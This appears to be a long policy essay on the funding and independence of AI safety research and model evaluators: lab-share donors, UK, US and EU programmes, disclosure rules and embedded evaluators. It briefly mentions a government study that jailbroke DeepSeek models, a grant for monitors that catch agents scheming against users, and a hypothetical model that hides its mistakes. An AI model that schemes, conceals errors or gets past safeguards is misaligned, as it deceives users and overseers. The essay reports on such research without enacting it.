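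Not every investor reasons this way. On the day Anthropic went public, Moskovitz told the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had invested in the company to promote safety, and that Anthropic and the other frontier labs should slow down.

### How few people decide

A handful of donors would have great influence over the field even if lab shares never fell. If Moskovitz and Tuna again supply four-fifths of Coefficient Giving's money, their share of its planned $1 billion for 2026 is about $800 million. With $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, the total is roughly $834 million, or 45 per cent of the philanthropic funding forecast for the year. These donors might hold back a line of research just by declining to fund it.

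Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) introduces a podcast in which he argued that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024, and that this limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. Habryka raises money in the same field, so he is not a neutral witness. But his complaint suggests that a donor's concern about public image can narrow the choice of research even when the donor's shares play no part. Moskovitz has since helped to fund Lightcone Commons, so the disagreement did not end the relationship.

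Some funders also rely on the same people to assess grants, so an applicant who approaches a second funder may be judged by one of the same people. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is one of fifteen confirmed evaluators for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme.

The clearest recent case of a funder acting on a researcher's opinions came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It announced its main recommendations for 2026 on 30 September. On 3 October it publicly withdrew one of them, a grant to an individual, because of public statements that had since come to its attention, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The donors would not pay the rest of the money, although the fund had already paid an earlier grant to the same person.

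Private donors are entitled to choose whom they support, and many people would defend a funder that refused to pay someone whose statements it found abhorrent. The episode is still a concern for independence because the funder's stated reason was about speech, not research. If the field had a hundred separate funders, one researcher would have lost one grant. But the two donors behind this round are among the largest in the field, so other grantees have reason to be careful about what they say on any subject.

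The fund's organisers had already had trouble with contested grants that year. In September their chief executive acknowledged that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that they had not gone ahead with some applications the fund's own evaluators had recommended. The fund has since set up a panel of nine outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on disputed proposals, and has publicly named only four of them.

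The fund spreads some of its power. About 40 people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 from which they can approve quick grants, and an applicant who wins one is guaranteed a place in the next main round. More than 95 per cent of the applications considered in past main rounds had won such a grant. An unpopular researcher therefore needs to persuade only one of these people to get a hearing, but the donors still decide whether to pay the larger sum.

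### Evaluators and their donors

The conflict is sharpest for organisations that test the labs' models. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, published an open letter on "embedded evaluators", who would work inside a frontier lab as resident inspectors do at nuclear power stations. The letter said they should be meaningfully independent. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the organisations making this demand would not meet it themselves.

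He mapped the forum's links to companies and charities and repeatedly found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. The chief executive of Guidelight, a forum member, had worked on policy at OpenAI and then run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another forum member. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and has since joined Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife.

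Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying the people who inspect BP and Shell. He expects people to object that some donors have moved their shares into charities and some former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this misses the point because the public judges the arrangement, not the motives of the people in it. He also uses METR's own standard for conflicts of interest, which asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust the work less after learning the details.

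The map is good evidence that an outsider might doubt the evaluators' independence, but it does not test whether any evaluation was too lenient. It counts any shared employer or donor as a link, even one with little influence, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that some members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, are outside the network. The oil comparison is also imperfect. The tobacco industry's lawyers chose research projects to protect cigarettes, while the field's largest donor is publicly asking the labs to slow down. The comparison better fits lab founders and employees who give while they still hold shares and run the company, and their giving is about to grow.

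Some funders have tried to remove the conflict. On 22 October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures will donate to the Against Malaria Foundation any shares they acquire by investing in AI and biosecurity companies. They aim to keep their AI policy funding free of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Its conflict-of-interest rules also bar staff from trading shares on a restricted list.

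The policy described in Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) applies to future equity. It does not clearly cover the much larger Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved in 2025.

The shares could also help Coefficient Giving indirectly, because it already funds the malaria charity. If it planned to give the charity $100 million next year and the charity then sold $40 million of donated lab shares, Coefficient Giving could cut its grant to $60 million without leaving the charity worse off, and spend the other $40 million on AI policy. Economists look for the same kind of displacement when governments fund charities. There is no sign that Coefficient Giving intends to do this, and it could rule it out by promising that donated shares will come on top of its planned grants.

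The Astralis Foundation has a simpler answer, which is to refuse all money from major AI companies and their employees. It has still grown, raising and spending more than $30 million in its first 18 months and raising more than $60 million in 2026 by August. It aims to make $100 million of grants in 2027. Manifund's description of the rule, however, does not mention outside investors who own lab shares. Astralis will also forgo more money each year, because Anthropic's staff are about to become some of the richest potential donors to AI safety. Refusing their donations leaves that money to funders with looser rules.

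Evaluators could also answer Bak-Coleman with the work they publish. For example, an evaluator that depends on philanthropic money might examine a lab's argument that its models pose little risk, agree with the conclusion but find the lab's evidence weak, and publish both judgements a month before the lab sells shares to the public.

If an evaluator criticized a lab's work but agreed with its main conclusion, the review would be evidence against the idea that donors' ties to the lab keep the evaluator quiet, because the criticism could cost those donors money. The evidence would be inconclusive, since readers could not tell whether the evaluator had softened a harsher verdict.

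Donors could also push researchers toward harsher conclusions. Many fund AI safety because they think AI is dangerous, so they may hope for a severe review, and harsh language alone does not prove that a review is independent of them.

A better test would have two evaluators review the same Anthropic and OpenAI models with equal access, one funded by donors who own Anthropic shares and the other only by Astralis. If the shares bias the first evaluator, it should be gentler than the second on Anthropic but not on OpenAI. Comparing the gap between their ratings of Anthropic's models with the gap between their ratings of OpenAI's would account for one lab being safer or one evaluator being stricter in general.

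## Government funders and their own interests

Most public funders own no shares in AI labs, but they have their own interests, such as economic growth and national security. How much these interests affect a researcher depends mainly on who chooses the grants and how long the money lasts.

### Keeping ministers away from grants

Many countries fund research through arm's-length agencies, public bodies that choose individual grants without ministers. Under Britain's Haldane principle, ministers may decide how much to spend and on which broad themes, but experts should judge the proposals. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires ministers to have regard to this principle when they direct UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

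The European Research Council, which funds science across the EU, gives researchers considerable freedom. A group of 22 scientists sets its strategy, applicants choose their own subjects, and panels of researchers judge proposals on scientific quality alone. Grants usually last up to five years, and the money comes from a seven-year EU budget.

Arm's-length agencies and peer review make interference harder to hide, but it is still possible. Suppose a minister dislikes a study of how chatbots change people's votes. A minister who signs off each grant can quietly drop the study from the list. With an arm's-length agency, the minister would have to announce a theme that excluded such work or cut the agency's whole budget, and either would appear in public documents. Peer review makes it difficult to reward a weak applicant for agreeing with the government, but reviewers can only rank the proposals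 that a call invites.

Britain's AI Security Institute has much less distance from ministers. It describes itself as a directorate of DSIT, the science ministry. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

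Closeness to ministers also has advantages. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes how the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. He asked the institute to publish the letter and called for international agreement on keeping humans in control. Few university researchers could get a finding to a head of government so quickly. But the public saw the letter because Burnham wanted it published, and he might not have wanted that if it had criticised his own policy.

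Canada has tried to get the benefits of both researcher-led and government-directed work from one institute. CIFAR, a research organisation outside government, runs projects that researchers propose, while the National Research Council does the work that the government asks for.

### The Alignment Project

The British institute's main grant programme, the Alignment Project, opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million, according to the UK government's notice for applicants, *The Alignment Project*. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, UKRI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and three other funders backed it alongside the British institute. In February 2026, money from OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and others raised the total to more than £27 million. Manifund found no published amount for the Tactical Opportunities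 Fund's share, and only OpenAI's is widely known, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the money comes from taxes.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5 per cent, with an average grant of about £450,000. The institute's earlier grants for protecting infrastructure and other social systems from AI failures were about as hard to win. Its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports that it chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000.

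Applicants to the Alignment Project first sent a short outline, which scientists at the AI Security Institute judged on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with one of these scientists, its research sponsor. A separate panel assessed the finished proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might argue for proposals they had helped to write. The sponsors' free advice is valuable to newcomers from other fields, but it also gives the institute its best chance to steer a project, at a stage when few applicants would refuse a suggestion.

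Many of the winning projects have no obvious use to a ministry. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The nonprofit LawZero is building an AI system that separates fact from opinion and has as little ability as possible to act on goals of its own.

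Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The other six members are Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser, Andrea Lincoln, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Marcelo Mattar. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The AI Security Institute asks the advisers to guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing grants, and it promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment. LawZero may well have earned its grant on merit, and the institute could remove doubt about this by publishing which advisers saw which proposals and who stepped aside.

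The grant terms limit researchers' freedom more than the choice of projects does. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones, and makes one advance payment only in exceptional cases. A small nonprofit therefore has to find the first month's salaries elsewhere. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. Grantees own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free, permanent licence that it can pass on to others, apparently including its company backers. Funders settle any limits on publication case by case, and the institute told applicants to check the requirements before releasing results.

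Projects that the institute pays for directly should last four to six months, while the recommended length across the whole fund is 6 to 24 months. The difference is probably because government departments find it hard to carry money from one financial year to the next. If Azoulay and colleagues are right that long and forgiving grants produce bolder science, the public part of the fund may encourage it least.

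Ministers promised a second round of Alignment Project grants for the summer of 2026. By August, the AI Security Institute was telling applicants on the project's web page that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A team that had hired someone in the hope of a second grant would have had to let them go. In October the Treasury gave the institute an extra £120 million for testing AI systems, research and technical standards, but did not mention the Alignment Project.

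### What the companies' money added, and what it could buy

If grants had averaged £450,000 regardless of the fund's size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 of the 60 projects and OpenAI's £5.6 million for another 12. The timing fits OpenAI's account that its money went to proposals the reviewers had already assessed, since teams submitted full proposals by 15 October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant four months later.

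This calculation assumes that nobody else would have filled the gap. The institute had £66 million for the year and could have covered OpenAI's share with less than a tenth of it. If ministers had been ready to do that, the company saved them money and added no research. OpenAI may also have taken the £5.6 million from other safety work, and its announcement did not explain what it would otherwise have done with the money. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants to its Challenge Fund should propose research that would not happen without the grant. The institute could also ask its backers whether their money would add research that would not otherwise happen.

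The fund's earlier backers had more opportunity than OpenAI to influence the selection, because the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. Suppose the panel ranks 60 proposals and public money pays for the first 40. A company that pays for the next 12 in order is following the panel's ranking. But if it skips number 45, a plan to test whether its own model hides mistakes, and pays for number 53 instead, it has stopped a project that the panel preferred, and nobody could tell from the list of winners. There is no sign that any company did this, and a company might also skip a proposal only because it wanted to fund work closer to its expertise.

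Companies that pay into a government fund probably gain more from the association than from the scoring, because they can point to the fund when critics say they neglect safety. The government also benefits. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister, called the companies' support invaluable. Ministers who have publicly welcomed a gift may be slower to criticise the giver, although £5.6 million is a small sum for either side to lose.

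### Dependence on labs and on Washington

The institute has a much bigger reason to stay on good terms with the labs. It has no legal power to make a company share a model, so its testing before release depends on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

That goodwill turned out to depend on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models. Stan (2026) quoted a blunter explanation in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*: "Because they're American companies". Access stopped for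 17 days. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph.

A foreign government had interrupted the institute's work without affecting its staff or budget, and more British public funding could not have prevented this. The interruption was short, but a model can go from its last tests to public release in less than 17 days, and British testers would have had no way to delay the release.

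Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models under the AI Act in order to evaluate them, a power Britain lacks. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At least on paper, then, the Commission's AI Office does not need a lab's voluntary cooperation to test its models. But the office contracts out its technical safety work and sets the questions itself, as in its 2025 tender. European researchers who want to choose their own questions have to apply to the European Research Council, which has no right of access to any model.

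### Safety research as industrial policy

British ministers often justify safety research by its economic benefits. When the first Alignment Project grants came out, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described trust as one of the biggest barriers to using AI and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". A funder that wants people to trust AI has a reason to like reassuring results, but it also has a reason to want accurate ones, because the public would trust AI less after a disaster that the government's testers had missed.

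The Treasury's October package gave £120 million to the institute and another £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies. The British government therefore pays for AI safety tests and owns stakes in AI companies, much like the donors who hold shares in Anthropic. This conflict of interest is weak so far, because the institute mostly tests large American models and the fund invests in much smaller British companies. It would become serious if one of those companies built a frontier model.

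Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more for British business by helping companies that test and certify AI win public contracts. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They advise against making the institute a research funder, because its technical staff are scarce and should do work that only the institute can do. Their plan would probably make good use of its expertise, but an institute responsible for the growth of British testing companies would find it awkward to announce that one of them did poor work.

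### The American programmes

The NSF's earlier safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, began in 2023 with $20 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Its first awards came to about $11 million. The call excluded projects that would make a system safer only by improving its ordinary performance, which stopped applicants from relabelling general machine learning research as safety. The donors helped create a public programme on a subject they cared about, but NSF reviewers chose the projects. OpenAI later played a similar role in Britain, though the NSF's donors were involved from the start and so had more chance to influence the programme's purpose.

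The US AI Safety Institute began in late 2023 as part of NIST, the government's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies, but also told it to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that burdens American technology. Its budget is less than a sixth of the British institute's.

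One of the renamed centre's first big studies, in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Using a common method of getting round safeguards, testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The gap is too large to blame on a slanted method. The choice of subject suited Lutnick, who presented the result as proof of American superiority. The centre could run every test scrupulously and still give a one-sided picture if it published more about the faults of foreign models than about those of American models.

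DARPA, the NSF and CAISI launched AI Forge, their university research programme, in June 2026. Companies do not appear to pay for it, but they helped decide what it studies. According to DARPA (2026), eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the research challenges at a workshop in January 2026. The challenges are due to be updated every six months.

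Agencies then choose among the universities. According to GovSignals, which hosts the programme's site, a Governing Council selects the teams after a pitch day, and Riverside Research, a nonprofit, signs contracts with them. After twelve months the teams demonstrate their results to the council. The sponsors include the Air Force and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm.

DARPA argues that many of the AI problems most important for national security have no immediate commercial use, so companies neglect them. That is a sound reason for public funding, and a safety foundation might support much of the same research. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, supporters welcomed the programme as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems. However, the operator of a military AI system may consider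 it safe because it reliably obeys, while the people it is used against may disagree. The call for proposals offers little to researchers who want to study that disagreement.

The table compares AI Forge with the other two public programmes.

| | Alignment Project | AI Forge | European Research Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The institute, with outside advisers | Agencies, after a workshop with companies and security officials | Applicants |
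| Who chooses the projects | A selection board, after a separate panel; funders may add their own scores | A Governing Council | Panels of scientists |
| Usual length | 6 to 24 months; 4 to 6 if the institute pays directly | 12 months | Up to 5 years |
| Role of AI companies | Some contribute money | Eight helped to define the challenges | None in choosing grants |

### Grants ended for their subject

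The strongest evidence that a government will interfere with research comes from the United States. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that did not fit its new priorities, naming work on diversity and misinformation as examples. It ended more than 1,500 within a few months. The NIH had already cancelled hundreds of grants on subjects such as diversity, gender identity and vaccine hesitancy. Peer reviewers had approved these projects, and in most cases the agencies did not accuse the researchers of doing bad work.

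Researchers and states sued over the NIH cancellations, and in June 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled them unlawful and ordered the agency to restore the grants. About $783 million of grants were at stake. In August the Supreme Court blocked much of that order by five votes to four in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. It held that claims for grant money probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly hears disputes over government contracts. A different majority left in place Young's ruling against the NIH's internal guidance. A scientist could therefore successfully challenge the policy and still have to start a separate case for the money, and the laboratory might have closed by then.

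Other researchers had more success in court. In June 2025, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ordered several agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. In September, Allison Burroughs, a judge in Boston, found that the government had violated Harvard's right to free speech by cutting off the university's research money. The administration said it would appeal.

President Trump also changed how agencies choose future grants. An executive order of August 2025 tells political appointees to review new awards using their own judgement and to treat peer reviewers' scores as advice. It also tells agencies to write grant terms that let them end awards more easily. An American researcher can now lose a grant because a political appointee objects to it, when a British researcher with UKRI money would probably keep theirs.

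AI safety has gained from some of the same priorities. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended more research on interpretability, control and robustness, and AI Forge builds on that plan. A university might have lost a grant to study how AI spreads false claims and won another to study how a model represents such claims internally. Both projects bear on AI safety, but only the second suited the administration, and a new president could reverse that preference.

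### Whether public funders are captured

Founders Pledge worried that AI companies might come to control the officials who regulate them. Some evidence supports this worry, since labs help write AI Forge's challenges, pay into the Alignment Project and can refuse British testers access. But the British institute has also found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, funded Bengio's nonprofit, and warned the Prime Minister about the direction the labs were taking. Finding vulnerabilities is weak evidence of independence, because labs want to know about such flaws before customers find them. The warning is stronger evidence, because it led Burnham to call for outside experts to check what developers do, which the labs might find expensive.

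The case that politicians steer research is much stronger, at least in the United States, where agencies cancelled grants and openly gave their subject as the reason. The Foundation for Freedom Online feared that officials would use safety funding to control speech. The American government instead ended research on misinformation, a field the group opposed, so the group was right to suspect political control but wrong about the direction. British ministers have also narrowed their institute's remit, but there is no comparable record of them cancelling grants already awarded.

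Outsiders could test the claim about companies if the institute published information it already holds. It could release each funder's scores for the 101 shortlisted proposals, without names. If a company scored proposals that threatened its products lower than the panel did, the company had used its influence. The institute could also list every model it has tested, including those whose results it kept private. Researchers could then check whether it publishes fewer critical findings about OpenAI and Anthropic, which back its fund, than about Meta, which does not. Differences in access would complicate this comparison, because the institute may know more about the labs that cooperate with it.

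Researchers could test for political steering by comparing the pre-2025 review scores of cancelled American grants with those of other projects in the same competitions. If the cancelled grants scored as well, politicians removed research that experts had judged equally good. Researchers could also compare the subjects of new NSF awards in the two years before and after a change of president, and do the same for UKRI and a change of government. If Britain's arm's-length rules work, the mix of subjects should shift less there.

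## Rules meant to separate the payer from the research

Companies, donors and governments all have interests in what safety researchers find, so replacing one funder with another changes the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. The alternative is to let interested parties pay but limit their influence over the research. Six common ways to do this are disclosure, guaranteed publication rights, pooled funds, compulsory levies, matched public and company money, and caps on any one funder's share.

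### What each arrangement protects

Suppose a lab supplies half of an evaluator's $4 million budget, and the evaluator finds that the lab's new model hides its mistakes. If the only rule is disclosure, the evaluator must name the lab as a funder, but the lab may still have chosen the question and delayed the report, and it can stop paying. A guarantee of publication gets the report out on time but doesn't protect the evaluator's budget the following year.

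The managers of a pooled fund choose the evaluator, so the lab cannot drop it. The lab can still leave the fund, unless the payment is a compulsory levy. Matching adds a government funder that may want the finding published. A cap of 25 per cent on each funder's share would limit the evaluator's loss to a quarter of its income if one funder withdrew, but a funder at the cap can give more only when others do.

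| Arrangement | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nothing directly, though readers can discount the result | All five parts |
| Guaranteed publication rights | Publication | Question, method, access, livelihood |
| Pooled fund | Question and method, if a separate body chooses the grants | Access; livelihood, if payers can leave |
| Compulsory levy | Livelihood, since payers cannot leave after a bad result | Access and publication; question and method, if payers negotiate how to spend the money |
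| Matched public and company money | Question and method, if neither payer controls the choice | Access; livelihood, if either payer leaves |
| Cap on one funder's share | Livelihood | Question, method, access, publication |

A lab could accept all six rules and still give outside researchers access to its models only through the interface its customers use.

### Matched money: the Health Effects Institute

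American regulators and vehicle makers have shared the cost of air pollution research since 1980 through the Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit. The Environmental Protection Agency pays about half of its core budget, and the vehicle makers pay the rest. One committee of scientists chooses the studies. A second committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the results and publishes its comments alongside them. The institute publishes its findings regardless of which sponsor they favor.

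Its best-known test came from research it had not funded. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After they allowed for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. In a larger study of about 550,000 people, which used American Cancer Society data, the death rate was 17 per cent higher in the most polluted areas than in the least polluted.

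The EPA relied on both studies in 1997 when it set the first American limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and instead asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

The institute's expert panel chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked samples of the data against the original records and repeated the calculations. It then tried other statistical models and added factors the first researchers had left out, such as other pollutants and local economic conditions. In 2000 it reported differences of 28 and 18 per cent, almost the same as the originals. It also found that the risk seemed higher for people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide was linked to deaths too, so fine particles might not be the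 whole explanation.

The carmakers had helped pay for a result that supported stricter limits, but the EPA had wanted that result, so the reanalysis alone does not show that the institute could disappoint both sponsors. A later episode is better evidence. In 2002, researchers funded by the institute at Johns Hopkins discovered that a default setting in their software had exaggerated the short-term effect of particles on deaths. The institute published corrected figures in 2003, and the main estimate fell by at least a third.

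The institute's two sponsors want different things, so each has a reason to object if the other gains influence. Britain's Alignment Project also combines public and company money, but ministers who want the AI industry to grow have less reason to oppose the labs. Access to evidence differs too. Krewski's team saw confidential records because Harvard and the American Cancer Society agreed, and anyone could measure the air, but only a lab can let outsiders see how it trained a model.

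### What the tobacco council lacked

Cigarette companies announced their research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, in a January 1954 advertisement that ran in more than 400 American newspapers. A board of reputable scientists reviewed proposals for the committee.

The Council for Tobacco Research had no payer who would gain from a finding that smoking caused cancer. Its lawyers could fund "special projects" without going through its scientific board. Researchers also had no secure right to publish. In the early 1970s the council paid Freddy Homburger, a scientist in Massachusetts, to expose hamsters to cigarette smoke. He later testified that the council changed his grant to a contract partway through so that it could control publication, and threatened to end his funding if he described the growths he found as cancer.

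A publication clause would have protected Homburger's paper, but he also needed a funder that could not punish him for publishing it by denying his next grant. The council survived until 1998, when the cigarette companies agreed to close it as part of a settlement with American states.

### Does disclosure change behaviour?

Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt, but experiments suggest that it can backfire. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins that they could see only from a distance, with advice from people who had examined it closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose how they were paid. The volunteers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, and their estimates rose from about $17 without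 disclosure to $18 with it.

The stakes were small, and a scientist with a reputation to protect may behave better than an adviser in a laboratory experiment. Disclosure can also discourage people from accepting a conflict of interest. In a 2014 study by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could choose their incentives were more likely to reject the conflicted ones if they expected to disclose them.

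Expert readers do not use disclosures well either. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors descriptions of invented drug trials. Compared with government funding, company funding roughly halved the odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug, but doctors discounted rigorous company trials as much as weak ones. In a 2019 trial at an emergency medicine journal, Leslie John and colleagues showed some peer reviewers the authors' conflicts of interest and withheld them from others. The two groups rated the papers almost identically.

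Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* goes further than most disclosures in AI safety. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Readers who know this can be careful with Transluce's work on Anthropic, but they can't tell how much to discount it.

### The AI Safety Fund

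The labs' AI Safety Fund began with one of the Health Effects Institute's safeguards, since an outside nonprofit ran it, but no government paid into it. Its backers were the four labs, Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences.

The fund's most recent grants gave 11 organisations more than $5 million in total. The Frontier Model Forum says they were chosen from more than 100 proposals. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, received money to build monitors that could catch AI agents scheming against their users. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would help someone cause large-scale harm. The fund did not avoid awkward subjects, since either project could embarrass the labs.

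The choice of grantees is harder to judge. The calls for proposals went out under the Meridian Institute in late 2024, but the Forum was in charge by the time it announced the winners in December 2025. It described the review as rigorous but did not name the reviewers.

The fund did much less for researchers' livelihoods. Its grants averaged about $450,000, and the companies have shown no sign of refilling it. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Even if the four labs had supplied the whole $10 million, each would have paid only about $2.5 million. The companies could end the fund without objecting to any finding, because they had never promised to keep paying.

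Two of its grantees now assess companies that paid for it. SecureBio assesses Anthropic, and Apollo Research assesses OpenAI. A pooled grant ties an evaluator to a company less closely than a direct payment does, but an evaluator that hopes for another grant still has a reason to stay on good terms with the industry body.

### Who may pay an evaluator

METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and bars donations that employees of frontier labs make or direct. Its money comes from foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the British AI Security Institute, with a small contract from the European AI Office. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to remove any tie that would make a reasonable outsider trust an assessment less, and discloses those it cannot remove.

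The rule on donations covers current lab employees but not former executives or investors. For example, METR receives support from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife. The rule also doesn't clearly cover a lab employee who gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR. Closing these gaps would mean turning down money in a field with few donors.

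Transluce accepts money from lab employees and would accept it from labs, including payment for evaluations, though it had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. It would disclose any such payment and require the lab to do the same. Staff cannot evaluate a developer if they or their spouses have a significant financial interest in it. If Transluce had applied METR's rule in 2025, it would have lost 38 per cent of its revenue. METR's rule better protects an evaluator's livelihood from the labs, but an evaluator can afford it only if other donors will pay.

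Anthropic has taken the opposite approach with Accenture, the consultancy it chose in September 2026 to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest customer for Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet. The AI Safety Fund was a pooled source, but it made research grants and was far too small for this work, with a total budget equal to one per cent of Anthropic's $1 billion.

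### The letter on embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter on placing evaluators inside labs, has the same date as the Accenture announcement, 18 September. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Its conditions cover all five parts of independence to some degree:

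- **Question and method:** evaluators keep full editorial control, and companies do not retaliate against them for choosing reasonable methods.
- **Access:** evaluators see the same systems and data as the company's own senior risk staff, apart from sensitive information about customers and other third parties.
- **Publication:** companies can ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as security and intellectual property.
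- **Livelihood:** evaluators have funding that would continue after an unwelcome finding, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

The signatories accept companies paying evaluators, provided the payment does not depend on the findings and the evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture does not appear to meet the second condition. The signatories do not say who would supply the secure funding. An evaluator on a one-year contract could satisfy the ban on conditional payment and still worry about renewal.

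Recent agreements meet some of these conditions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises METR employee-like access and lets it publish its results. The first test of that promise was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to tell readers which findings depended on the missing evidence.

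OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms for Apollo Research, which will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the access fell short of what Sam Altman had promised.

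The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, for evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the company at the time, but not whether they left recently or have a job offer. One evaluator on METR's October assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

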